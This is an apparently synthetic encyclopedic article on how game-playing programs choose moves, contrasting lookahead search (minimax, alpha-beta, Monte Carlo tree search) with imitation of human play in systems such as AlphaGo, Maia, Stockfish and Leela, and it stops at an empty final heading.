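# Lookahead Search and Learned Imitation in Game-Playing AI

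## Two ways to choose a move

Game-playing programs choose moves in games such as chess, poker or the East Asian board game Go. Researchers have used them as test cases for artificial intelligence since the first electronic computers, because the rules are exact and the winner is clear. Two victories made the field famous. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professional Go players, by four games to one.

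A program can choose its move by lookahead, working out what could follow each move and picking the one with the best prospects. It can also choose by imitation, learning from game records which moves strong players make in similar positions and making a move like theirs. Deep Blue depended on lookahead. AlphaGo combined the two, which raises the question of how much of its strength came from each.

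### The tree and the dictionary

The possible continuations of a game form a tree with the current position at its root. Each legal move is a branch to a new position, each reply is a branch from there, and every path ends in a win, a loss or a draw. A single move by one player is a ply, so a move and its reply make two plies. Chess and Go have no dice or hidden cards, so every position has a definite result under perfect play. Working backwards from the ends of the tree, with each player choosing the best branch at every turn, gives that result.

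Chess has too many possible continuations for a machine to check them all. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move and its reply create roughly 1,000 possibilities. A game lasts about 40 such pairs, which gives 10^120 variations. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the division actually gives about 10^106 years. He also imagined a game between two players with unlimited intellects. They would sit down, draw colours and survey the pieces, and then either one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

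Go has far more possible sequences of moves than chess. A game with b legal moves per position and a length of d plies contains about b^d sequences. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) use this formula to estimate 35^80 sequences for chess, which is between 10^123 and 10^124, and 250^150 for Go, which is close to 10^360. Because the number of sequences grows exponentially with depth, faster hardware helps little. A chess program that examines every sequence can search only about two plies further on a computer a thousand times faster.

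A machine can play some games without searching a tree of moves. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, binary arithmetic on the pile sizes shows who is winning. Nobody knows a similar formula for chess.

Shannon considered a second perfect machine that was equally impractical, a dictionary listing every possible position with the right move. He estimated the number of entries at 10^43. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) gives a better estimate, based on testing a random sample of two million candidate positions for legality. There are far fewer positions than variations because many different orders of moves lead to the same position, but there are still far too many to list.

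Real programs approximate these two machines. Lookahead explores a small part of the tree and estimates the rest. Imitation approximates the dictionary with a neural network trained on some millions of its entries. The network has to generalise to positions outside that set, which after the opening means nearly all the positions it meets.

### Policies, values and search

The network that replaces the dictionary is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability, p(a|s), to each legal move a in position s. A value function, v(s), estimates how likely the player to move is to win from s. Engineers can train a network to make this estimate or write a cruder substitute by hand. Shannon's version adds up material (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3 each, pawn 1) and makes small corrections for weak pawns and the number of available moves. Its output is a score in pawns rather than a probability,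 but it also estimates how favorable a position is.

Policies need examples to learn from. In imitation learning, also known as behavioural cloning, the examples are moves recorded from other players, and training raises the probability that the policy gives to the move the player made. This procedure rewards matching the recorded moves, not winning. In self-play, the program generates its own examples by playing against itself or its earlier versions. DeepMind used both methods. Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by training on thousands of human games, while AlphaGo Zero started from completely random play and learned only from games against itself (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

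Search, or explicit lookahead, is a procedure that generates possible future positions, evaluates them and uses the results to choose a move. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2020) describes the classic chess program as having two parts, a search function and an evaluation function. Even a program that tries each legal move, scores the resulting positions with a value function and plays the best one is searching, one ply deep. A raw network, meaning a policy whose output is played directly, does not search.

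An old opening trap illustrates the difference. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bc4 d6 4. Nc3 Bg4 5. h3 Bh5, only a white knight stands between Black's bishop and White's queen. White moves the knight anyway, capturing a pawn (6. Nxe5), and Black can now take the queen, apparently for free. If Black does, White gives check with a bishop, the black king has only one legal move, and White's other knight delivers checkmate.

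Suppose a search program plays Black, examines every move to a fixed depth and counts only material. At one ply, taking the queen puts Black eight pawns ahead. At two plies White wins a piece back and the lead is five; at three it is seven. At each of these depths the capture scores better than any other move, so the program takes the queen and is mated. At four plies it finds the mate and rejects the capture. The sound move is to take the knight, which leaves Black a pawn down with a game still to play. The program needs no experience of this trap or any other to avoid it, but it must search four plies deep.

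An imitator calculates none of this. Its move depends on whose games it learned from. In a closely related version of the trap, 30% of the players in one large online database took the queen, according to the chess blog post *Queen Sacrifice TRAP!*. A policy that copied those players accurately would give the capture a probability of about 0.3. If the program picks its moves at random according to the policy, it takes the queen and loses its king about three times in ten. If it always plays the most probable move, it takes the queen only if no other move was more popular.

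One such imitator is Maia, described in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues trained it on games from the chess server Lichess to make human-like moves instead of optimal ones. The University of Toronto's *To err is not just human* reports that Maia is also good at predicting blunders. Training on stronger players' games would help, but indirectly. Strong players seldom get into this position, so the network would have to infer from other positions that taking the free queen is a mistake.

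### Everything to a fixed depth, or a few lines further

Shannon distinguished two ways to limit a search that cannot reach the end of the game. A type A program, like the searcher in the example, examines every move to a fixed depth, while a type B program examines only selected moves and follows them until the position settles.

Shannon thought type A would be both slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side means evaluating about 10^9 positions, which would take more than 16 minutes a move at one microsecond per position. The search also stops at the chosen depth even in the middle of an exchange, so it may score a position in which White has just captured a queen and Black is about to capture one back. Human masters examine far fewer positions. Shannon cites an experiment in which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess masters think aloud over a position. One of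 them considered 16 variations and 44 positions in all.

Type B therefore needs two extra rules. One tests whether a position is quiet enough to score, with no check on the board and no piece about to be captured. The other rates how much a move deserves exploring, favoring checks, captures and threats, and becomes stricter as the search goes deeper. The second rule is risky because it can discard good moves. In the trap above, White's best move is a knight move that leaves the queen to be taken, and a filter that rejected such moves would miss it. Shannon warned against screening out moves that merely look bad at first sight.

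According to the Chessprogramming wiki's article *Claude Shannon*, early programmers preferred type B until the 1970s, when faster processors and more efficient algorithms made type A programs stronger. Most later chess programs have stayed closer to type A but added some selectivity.

Learned policies later revived selective search. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) matched their program AlphaZero against Stockfish, a conventional champion program. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, yet over 100 games it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Its network steered the search towards promising moves, as Shannon's second rule was meant to do, and Silver and colleagues trace this selective style back to him. A policy can therefore guide a search instead of competing with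 it.

### Measuring strength

Saying how much a component adds to a program takes a unit, and the usual one is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score. If one player is rated d points above another, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76. The stronger player should collect some 76 points from 100 games. At equal ratings the formula gives 0.5, and at a gap of 400 points about 0.91.

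An expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it differs from the probability of winning where draws are common. A score of 76 points out of 100 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish without losing a game, which the formula converts to a gap of only about 100 rating points. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the rating scale in top-level chess compared with Go or shogi (Japanese chess). A gain of 100 rating points at the top of chess may therefore reflect a larger improvement in play than the same gain in Go.

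Ratings from different pools of players cannot be compared. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating in a pool would not change any predictions. The overall level is set by convention and is meaningful only among players connected by a chain of games. Lichess starts newcomers at 1500 and uses Glicko-2, a later relative of Elo's system, while the international chess federation, FIDE, uses Elo. Lichess tells users in *Chess rating systems* that its ratings are often higher than FIDE's and rank players only within its own pool.

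A rating gap between two versions of one program is meaningful if both played in the same tournament under the same conditions. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185. The highest FIDE chess rating ever, Magnus Carlsen's, is 2,882. The difference between these two ratings is meaningless because the games are different and because AlphaGo Zero's rating comes from an internal tournament among Go programs at five seconds a move. The same program would get a different rating with different thinking time or hardware.

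### Where lookahead can happen

Lookahead is most visible in play-time search, where a separate search procedure calls the network thousands of times before the program chooses a move. The network proposes moves and scores positions. An experimenter can switch the search off and let the network play on its own.

Lookahead can also be used earlier, to produce training data. A search is slow but usually picks better moves than the network that guides it, so the network can learn by copying the search's choices, as AlphaGo Zero did. Training a network to reproduce the output of a slower or stronger system is called distillation. The trained network is still an imitator, but it imitates a search. It may immediately play a move that the search needed a long calculation to find, without examining any future positions itself.

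Lookahead might also happen inside the network itself. A network passes a position through many layers before it produces an answer, and training could shape those layers to represent future moves. This lookahead would be learned rather than programmed, so there would be no switch to turn it off. Researchers could detect it only by examining the network's internal activity.

This complicates the obvious experiment of removing the search and measuring the drop in Elo. The drop measures what play-time search added to that particular network, but not how well the program would have played if lookahead had never been involved. A network like AlphaGo Zero's has learned from moves that a search selected, and any lookahead within its layers continues after the play-time search is removed.

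## Learning to play by predicting human moves

In behavioural cloning, every recorded move supplies one training example, which consists of the position before the move and the move the player chose.

The program first encodes the position as numbers. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, gave their network a set of 19-by-19 grids, some marking the stones of the player to move and others the opponent's. The network turns these numbers into a score for each move, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training then compares the probabilities with the recorded move, a, by calculating a loss:

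loss = −log p(a|s)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if the network gave the recorded move a probability of 90%, 1.20 if it gave 30%, and 4.61 if it gave 1%. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and moves on to the next examples.

The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the frequencies with which people choose each move. In the opening trap described earlier, 30% of players took the queen. A network that gives the capture a probability of 30% has an average loss of 0.61 when predicting whether a player takes the queen. A network that gives it 1% would play the position better, but its average loss is 1.39, so training would raise the probability of this blunder towards 30%.

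Researchers usually report accuracy instead of loss. They set some games aside before training, run the network on positions from those games, and count how often its most probable move matches the player's.

### Go networks before AlphaGo

Programs that predicted Go moves existed before deep learning, but they played badly. The best earlier system that Clark and Storkey knew of matched 41% of strong amateurs' moves, and its developers said it was not a strong player on its own. Clark and Storkey's eight-layer networks matched 44.4% of moves in games from the KGS Go server and 41.1% in a collection of professional games. Without looking ahead, they won between 85% and 91% of their games against GNU Go, a traditional search program. Against Fuego, one of the best programs of the time, they won 12% and 14%.

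In the same month, Maddison, Huang and colleagues reported results for larger networks trained on 27 million positions from KGS (*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2014). They varied the number of layers and the number of filters (pattern detectors) in each layer, and measured accuracy and playing strength.

| Network | Accuracy | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
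| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Aja Huang, a team member and 6-dan amateur, scored about 52% on the same prediction task, so the largest network was at least as good as a very strong player at predicting another player's moves. It did less well in games against Pachi, a program that chooses its moves by simulating continuations of the game, known as rollouts. The network won 47% of games when Pachi ran 10,000 rollouts per move and only 11% when it ran 100,000.

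AlphaGo started from a similar network, which Silver, Huang and colleagues trained on about 30 million KGS positions to predict human moves with 57.0% accuracy. They cited the 11% win rate of Maddison and colleagues' network against Pachi as the previous best for a network trained only on human moves.

Strength rises with accuracy within the table, but the relationship is looser between teams. Clark and Storkey's network matched 44.4% of moves and beat GNU Go in about 86% of games, while Maddison and colleagues' second network matched 48.0% and won only 62%. Maddison and colleagues told their networks how recently each stone had appeared on the board, whereas Clark and Storkey deliberately left out previous moves. A network can raise its accuracy by learning that experts tend to play near the last move, but in its own games the last move may have been a poor one by a weak opponent. Maddison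 and colleagues called this an interesting hypothesis but did not test it.

### Chess, from Maia to Maia-3

In chess, people have tried to predict human moves mostly to build sparring partners that play like a person of a given rating. Weakened engines imitate human play poorly. In *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, Marcus (2026) found that Stockfish, limited to a player's rating, chose the player's move only 24–40% of the time.

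The original Maia was a family of nine networks, each trained on Lichess players in one rating band between 1100 and 1900. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced them with a single network whose only inputs are the players' ratings and the current position. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) introduced Allie, which is built like a language model and reads a game as a sequence of moves to predict the next one. Its developers trained it on 91 million games. They also tested a version with search, but the policy without search already predicted moves better than Maia.

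Maia-3 followed in May 2026. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed it around the board's 64 squares and gave it the current position, the previous seven and both players' ratings. They trained it on Lichess blitz games, in which each player has a few minutes for the game, and sampled the games so that all skill levels counted equally.

Monroe and colleagues compared the models on a test that Allie's developers built from 884,049 positions in 2022 blitz games. The test leaves out the first five moves by each player, because a network can memorise common openings. It also leaves out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, which tend to be erratic. None of the models in this table uses search.

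| Model | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | 57.1% |

These percentages depend heavily on the test. Maia-2 scores 52.0% here, about 50% on Marcus's blitz positions from September 2026, and 53.25% in its developers' results, which average over skill groups. A gap of one or two percentage points between models from different papers may therefore come from the tests alone.

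A fairer comparison runs every model on the same new games. Marcus, who built Chessbook-1, did this on 28,000 blitz positions. Maia-3 and Chessbook-1 each predicted 57.3% of the moves, and Allie 2.0, a successor to Allie with 5.6 billion parameters, predicted 57.5%. That is a statistical tie, although Allie 2.0 is about 70 times the size of Maia-3. The extra size may help little because the remaining moves are hard for anyone to predict. Two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, so even a perfect model of human play would fall well short of 100%, though nobody has measured how far short.

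Most of the recent progress has come at higher ratings. *Matilda* (2026) separately compared the large Maia-3 with Maia-2 on rapid games, which are slower than blitz. Maia-3 did better by about 3 percentage points for players rated 900–1200 and by about 9 points for those rated 2500–2800.

Game history also helps predict human moves. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially when they added the seven previous positions, but adding 31 raised it no further. *Otter* (2026), a model that takes account of history and time, matches 55.2% of moves in rapid games, compared with 47.6% for a version limited to the current position. History helps because people follow plans and repeat their habits. The same information need not improve play, since the best move in chess does not depend on how the position arose, apart from a few rules such as those on castling and repetition.

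### Why matching most moves is not enough

Accuracy weights every position equally, but one position can decide a game. Marcus gives the example of a program that puts a 95% probability on the right move and 5% on strange blunders. Over 40 moves it will blunder twice on average, and it will play a whole game without a blunder only about 13% of the time (0.95^40). To have an even chance of a clean game, it would need a blunder rate below about 1.7% per move, an improvement that would barely change its accuracy.

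Some of the blunders come from the data, since an imitator such as Maia learns its players' mistakes along with their good moves. The choice of players to imitate therefore affects the program's strength. Maddison and colleagues gave their Go network the rank of the player it was to imitate and had it play a fixed opponent. It won 49% of games when set to 1 dan and 68% when set to 9 dan, with no other change.

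However, a policy set to a high rating does not always play at that level. Zhang and colleagues tested Allie's search-free policy on Lichess, setting it to each opponent's rating. It performed at 1134 against players rated around 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated around 2500, and it scored 11% against those above 2400. Zhang and colleagues report that the search-free versions lost pieces in ways that strong players do not. A 2500-rated player often avoids a losing move by calculating the reply, but the game record contains only the move played.

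The imitator's errors can also lead to positions unlike those in its training data. Clark and Storkey pointed out that a network, or its opponent, may create positions that rarely arise between professionals, and that training does not guarantee good play in them. One error then makes the next more likely, a problem researchers call compounding error.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a limit on how many more bad moves an imitator can be expected to make than its teacher. Suppose that a game lasts T moves, and that the imitator departs from its teacher's choice with average probability ε in the positions the teacher would reach. If errors had no lasting effect, they would add at most εT bad moves on average. But after one error takes the imitator outside those positions, it could in the worst case play badly on every remaining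 move. The limit is therefore εT² extra bad moves, which grows with the square of the game's length.

Take an imitator that errs on 1% of moves, with a teacher that never makes a bad one:

| Length of game | Isolated errors | Every move bad after the first error | Ross and Bagnell's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 moves | 0.4 bad moves | 7.2 | 16 |
| 80 moves | 0.8 bad moves | 25.3 | 64 |

When the game doubles in length, isolated errors double, the worst case grows about three and a half times, and the bound grows four times.

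The theorem explains how small errors can add up, but it can't be used to predict a chess program's rating. Under the theorem, every departure from the teacher is an error, even a switch to an equally good move. Maia-3 departs from the human move 43% of the time, which gives a bound of 688 bad moves in a game where it plays only 40. These networks also don't always fail in unfamiliar positions. In games made of random legal moves, Allie's most probable move was still legal 99.9% of the time, and 96.6% of the time when the king was in check. This doesn't show that the moves were good, since a legal move can still lose the queen.

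Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon later proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the teacher supplies the right move for positions the learner has reached. A database of old games cannot provide this, because the players are not available to judge new positions.

### Can an imitator outplay its teachers?

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an imitator can outplay the players it learned from, at least when those players are weak. The researchers trained chess networks of 50 million parameters on Lichess games, capping the players' ratings at 1000 for one network, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The networks received each game only as text, character by character, without a board or the rules.

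The researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how a program picks a move from its policy. The usual method raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, the program samples from the policy unchanged. When τ is close to 0, it almost always plays the most probable move.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. The team estimated these ratings from 300 games per network against Stockfish at three weakened levels, whose Lichess ratings it had measured in games against Maia. Under the Elo formula, a 450-point rating advantage would give the 1000-capped network an expected score of about 93 out of 100 against the best players it had learned from.

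Zhang, Zhu and colleagues explain the result as a majority vote. Suppose two players each find the right move in a position 40% of the time, but one otherwise makes mistake A and the other makes mistake B. A network trained on both gives the right move a probability of 40% and each mistake 30%. If it samples at τ = 1, it is right 40% of the time, no better than either player. At τ = 0.1 it is right about 90% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as τ approaches zero. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved more generally that when every player contributes equally in every position, a network that reproduces the average exactly cannot beat the best of them, but one that always plays the most probable move can.

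Their measurements fit this account. For the network capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position. A few positions improved much more than the rest, as expected if the vote mainly removed occasional blunders. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

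The network capped at 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from at any temperature. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, because a vote helps only if players make different mistakes. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in the data did vary less as the rating cap rose. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only three networks and leaves out most of the middlegame, where nearly every position is unique. Alternatively, 1500 may have been close to the highest rating that a network of this size could reach by learning from the text of the moves.

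A majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most players make. If most players took the queen in the opening trap, a network sampling at low temperature would almost always make the same blunder. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors, and say it is not evidence that a network can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

Allie's developers, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, set it to a rating of 2500 and tested it against opponents with that rating. Always playing its most probable move raised its performance from 2136 to 2260, still 240 points below the players it was imitating. They closed that gap only by adding search.

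## How a program looks ahead

Stockfish and most other chess engines search with a method called minimax, which they speed up with alpha-beta pruning. AlphaGo and its successors use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS).

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Minimax assumes that each player will choose whatever is best for that player. Suppose a program can play A, B or C, and its opponent has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions in pawns, with positive numbers in its own favour:

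| Program's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| B | −4 | +6 | 0 | −4 |
| C | +4 | +3 | +5 | +3 |

The opponent will pick the lowest number in whichever row the program chooses, so each move is worth its row's minimum. The +6 after B doesn't matter because the opponent would never allow it. The program plays C, and the predicted sequence, C followed by reply 2, is called the principal variation. In a deeper tree, the program repeats the calculation at every level, working back from the last positions to the first.

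Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. If the program goes through the table from left to right, starting at the top, the first row shows that A guarantees +1. The first reply to B scores −4, so the opponent can hold B to −4 or less. B therefore cannot beat A, and the program skips the other two replies. Their scores could not change the choice of move, because if reply 2 leads to +6, the opponent will avoid it, and if it leads to −20, B is even worse. The program still has to check all three replies to C, so it scores seven positions instead of nine.

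Alpha-beta pruning takes its name from two limits that the search updates as it runs. Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee itself, and beta is the score the opponent can already limit it to. Once a position's value is certain to fall outside these limits, the search stops examining that position.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it starts with C, which guarantees +3, it can reject A after one reply (+2) and B after one reply (−4), so it scores only five positions. With b legal moves per position and an even depth of d plies, a full minimax search scores b^d final positions, while alpha-beta with perfect ordering scores 2b^(d/2) − 1. For 30 legal moves and four plies, this reduces the count from 810,000 to 1,799, so the program can search about twice as deep with the same amount of work.

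Perfect ordering would require knowing the best moves in advance, but engines can guess well. They search one ply deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the moves that scored best in the previous search. They also try promising captures early and store each position's score in a table, in case a different order of moves leads to the same position.

### The horizon effect

Alpha-beta never changes the result of minimax, but that result can be wrong if the search stops at a bad moment. Suppose Black's bishop has no escape and White is about to capture it. Black's program searches four plies and counts material. After an ordinary move, it sees that it will lose the bishop and scores the position −3. But Black can also check the white king with a pawn that White is forced to capture, and then do the same with a second pawn. Those moves use up all four plies, so the search stops before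 the bishop is captured and the score is −2. The program therefore gives away two pawns and then loses the bishop anyway.

The chess programmer Hans Berliner named this the horizon effect in the 1970s. The program has only delayed the loss past the depth where its search stops. A deeper search moves the horizon further away, but a longer series of delaying moves can still push the loss beyond it.

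Most engines now follow Shannon's advice to score only quiet positions, so that they do not stop in the middle of an exchange. They use a quiescence search, which continues examining captures after the main search reaches its depth limit, until neither side has a good one left. For example, if White's queen took a defended pawn on the last ply, the program finds Black's recapture, and White's score drops from +1 to −8. At each step, the player to move may also decline to capture and accept the current score, since the rules do not require either player to continue an exchange.

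Quiescence search would not save the bishop. After the four plies, it is Black's turn and Black has nothing to capture, so the program keeps the score of −2. Engines can reduce this problem by searching further after a check. A program that looked one ply ahead and then ran a quiescence search limited to captures would also fall into the opening trap described earlier. It would take the queen because it would not examine White's final move, a knight move that gives mate without capturing anything.

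### Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax worked poorly in Go because Go has far more legal moves than chess and it is much harder to write a formula for who is ahead. Plaat recalls that game researchers had grown up with minimax and its principle of trying every move, since a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. MCTS, which arrived in 2006, instead samples some moves and deliberately leaves out others, and it worked much better in Go.

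Early MCTS programs scored a position by playing rollouts from it to the end of the game. AlphaGo combined rollouts with a value network, and AlphaGo Zero dropped them. For every move a in a position s, AlphaGo Zero's tree stores four numbers: the probability P that the policy gives the move, the number of visits N, the total W of the values found after it, and their average, Q = W/N. Silver and colleagues describe a search made up of many simulations, each of which has four steps:

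1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

   Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s,a))

   until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated. Here ΣN is the total number of visits to all the moves from s, and c is a constant.
2. **Expansion.** It adds a branch to the tree for each legal move from the new position, with no visits so far.
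3. **Evaluation.** The network examines the new position once. It produces a probability for each move and a value between −1, a certain loss, and +1, a certain win.
4. **Backup.** The program goes back along the path, adds one to each move's visit count and adds the new value to its total. It reverses the sign at each ply, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

Q measures how well a move has done so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus, which is largest for moves that the policy gives a high probability and the search has rarely visited. A larger c gives the bonus more weight, so the search spreads its visits across more moves. DeepMind tuned c automatically to make the program play as well as possible.

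For example, take a position with three moves, A, B and C, to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let c be 1. At the start every move scores zero, and the program breaks the tie in favour of the policy's first choice. Each row shows the scores before a simulation, the move it follows and the value it brings back, from the point of view of the player choosing among A, B and C:

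| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.8 |
| 3 | −0.02 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B | +0.4 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.20 | B | +0.2 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.22 | B | +0.3 |

The network's first evaluation of A is mildly favourable, at +0.2. The second simulation goes one ply further and finds an excellent reply for the opponent, which lowers A's average to −0.3. In the third simulation, A's score is −0.3 + 0.6 × √2 / 3, or about −0.02, while B's is 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42. The search therefore picks B, and continues to pick it. After six simulations, B has four visits, A has two and C has none.

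A's bonus keeps growing while the search tries other moves. If B's average stays at 0.3, the fourteenth simulation goes back to A. The growing bonus gives a move another chance if its early results were misleading.

After the last simulation, AlphaGo Zero chooses a move according to the visit counts. In competitive play it picks the move with the most visits, here B. The average value would be a less reliable guide, because a move visited once can have a high average by luck. A move gets many visits only if its results stay good as the search returns to it. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. After each turn it kept the part of the tree below the move played and reused it in the next search.

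MCTS averages its results, so it reacts more slowly to a refutation than minimax does. In the example, minimax would value A at −0.8 or lower as soon as it found the strong reply, whereas the MCTS average is still −0.3. The average approaches the minimax value as the search gives more of its visits to that reply.

But the search has to find the reply first. Suppose the policy gives a crushing reply a probability of only 0.1%, while the opponent's other replies average +0.3 for the opponent. With c at 1, the untried reply has a score of 0.001 × √n after n visits to the position. This score exceeds 0.3 only after more than 90,000 visits, so a search of 1,600 simulations would never try the reply. If the policy gave it a probability of 1%, about 900 visits could be enough. Shannon saw the same danger in selective search, but the moves neglected now depend on a learned policy.

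### Deep Blue, Stockfish and Leela

Deep Blue combined a fast alpha-beta search with an evaluation that relied very little on learning. Its creators, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, explain in *Deep Blue* (2002) that 480 special-purpose chips did most of the computation. The chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, and the team set most of the patterns' values by hand. In the 1997 match against Kasparov, the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second.

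Stockfish also began with a hand-written evaluation, but in 2020 its developers added a small neural network called an NNUE, a type first developed for shogi. Most neural networks are too slow for an engine that has to score millions of positions a second. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that NNUE saves time because a typical move changes only part of the network's calculation. When a piece moves from one square to another, the program can subtract the piece's old contribution, add the new one and reuse the rest. NNUE is therefore fast enough to run on ordinary processors, without graphics chips.

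In a test of 60,000 games, the version of Stockfish with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543 against the version with the hand-written evaluation, a gain of about 93 Elo points. Engine testers often play each opening twice, with the engines swapping colours, and count the pair as one result. According to the Stockfish 12 announcement, that release won at least ten times as many pairs as it lost against the previous release. The developers removed the hand-written evaluation altogether in Stockfish 16.1.

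Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a volunteer project started to recreate AlphaZero. It uses MCTS with a large network that supplies both a policy and a value. Monroe and colleagues built a recent version with the Chessformer design, which they also used for Maia-3. This version has 191 million parameters and needs 7.6 billion arithmetic operations to evaluate one position. Leela therefore examines far fewer positions than Stockfish and depends on evaluating each one better.

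| Engine | Search | What supplies the evaluation | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Alpha-beta | Hand-written rules | 126 million |
| Stockfish 18 (2026) | Alpha-beta | Small, fast network | More than 500 million |
| Leela, with an older convolutional network | MCTS | Large policy and value network | About 20,000 |

The speeds come from very different hardware. The Stockfish 18 announcement gives its figure for the most powerful machines available, while the Leela figure is an average for the graphics chips in Monroe and colleagues' tests. But a gap of about 25,000 times is far too large for hardware alone to explain.

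These engines also use their networks differently. Stockfish's network only scores positions, while hand-designed rules decide which moves to search first and how deeply. Leela's network scores positions and also guides the search with a policy, which estimates how promising each move is. A weak policy would waste many of Leela's few simulations on poor moves.

### Chess engines in 2026

Monroe and colleagues tested Leela's new network against its older convolutional network in three sets of 2,000 games, using the same search for both. In the fastest games, which gave the older version time for about 160,000 simulations per game, the new network won 846 games, lost 223 and drew 931. Its advantage was 112 Elo points at that speed, 111 with twice as much time and 105 with four times as much. These differences are within the margin of error, so the extra time had no clear effect on the advantage.

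For comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17. Some of Leela's gain could come from speed, since the new network needs about 40% less computation per position than the old one and both sides had the same time on the clock.

Leela has used Chessformer networks to win three events run by the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the best-known competition for chess programs. In January 2023 it won the TCEC Cup, a 32-engine knockout, by beating Stockfish 8½–7½ in the final. In 2024 it won two larger tournaments, Swiss 6 and Swiss 7, with Stockfish second in both. Leela's networks in these events were weaker than the 191-million-parameter version.

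Stockfish has won every TCEC championship, Cup and Swiss tournament since then. In the 2025 championship final it scored 57½ points out of 100 against Leela, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*. That score implies a lead of about 50 Elo points. Leela did not reach the next final, which ended in April 2026. Stockfish beat a newer engine, Reckless, 59–41 to take its twelfth title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela is still close in shorter matches, losing the November 2026 Cup final to Stockfish by only 12½–11½.

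Stockfish's other rivals in 2026 are more like it than like Leela. PlentyChess, the runner-up in that autumn's Swiss tournament, was early to use a small network that accounts for which pieces are under threat. According to its release notes, posted in TalkChess' *New engine releases & news H1 2026*, Stockfish and Reckless have since adopted the idea.

The results favour fast search with a small network, but they do not show that alpha-beta is a better algorithm than MCTS, because the engines also differ in their hardware and in how much testing their developers have done. Part of Stockfish's strength also comes from Leela. For version 19, released in September 2026, the developers used a strong Leela network to score hundreds of billions of training positions, and the Stockfish 19 announcement reports a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18. The small network is thus trained on the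 evaluations of a larger one that would be too slow for Stockfish to use during a game.

### Searching without the rules

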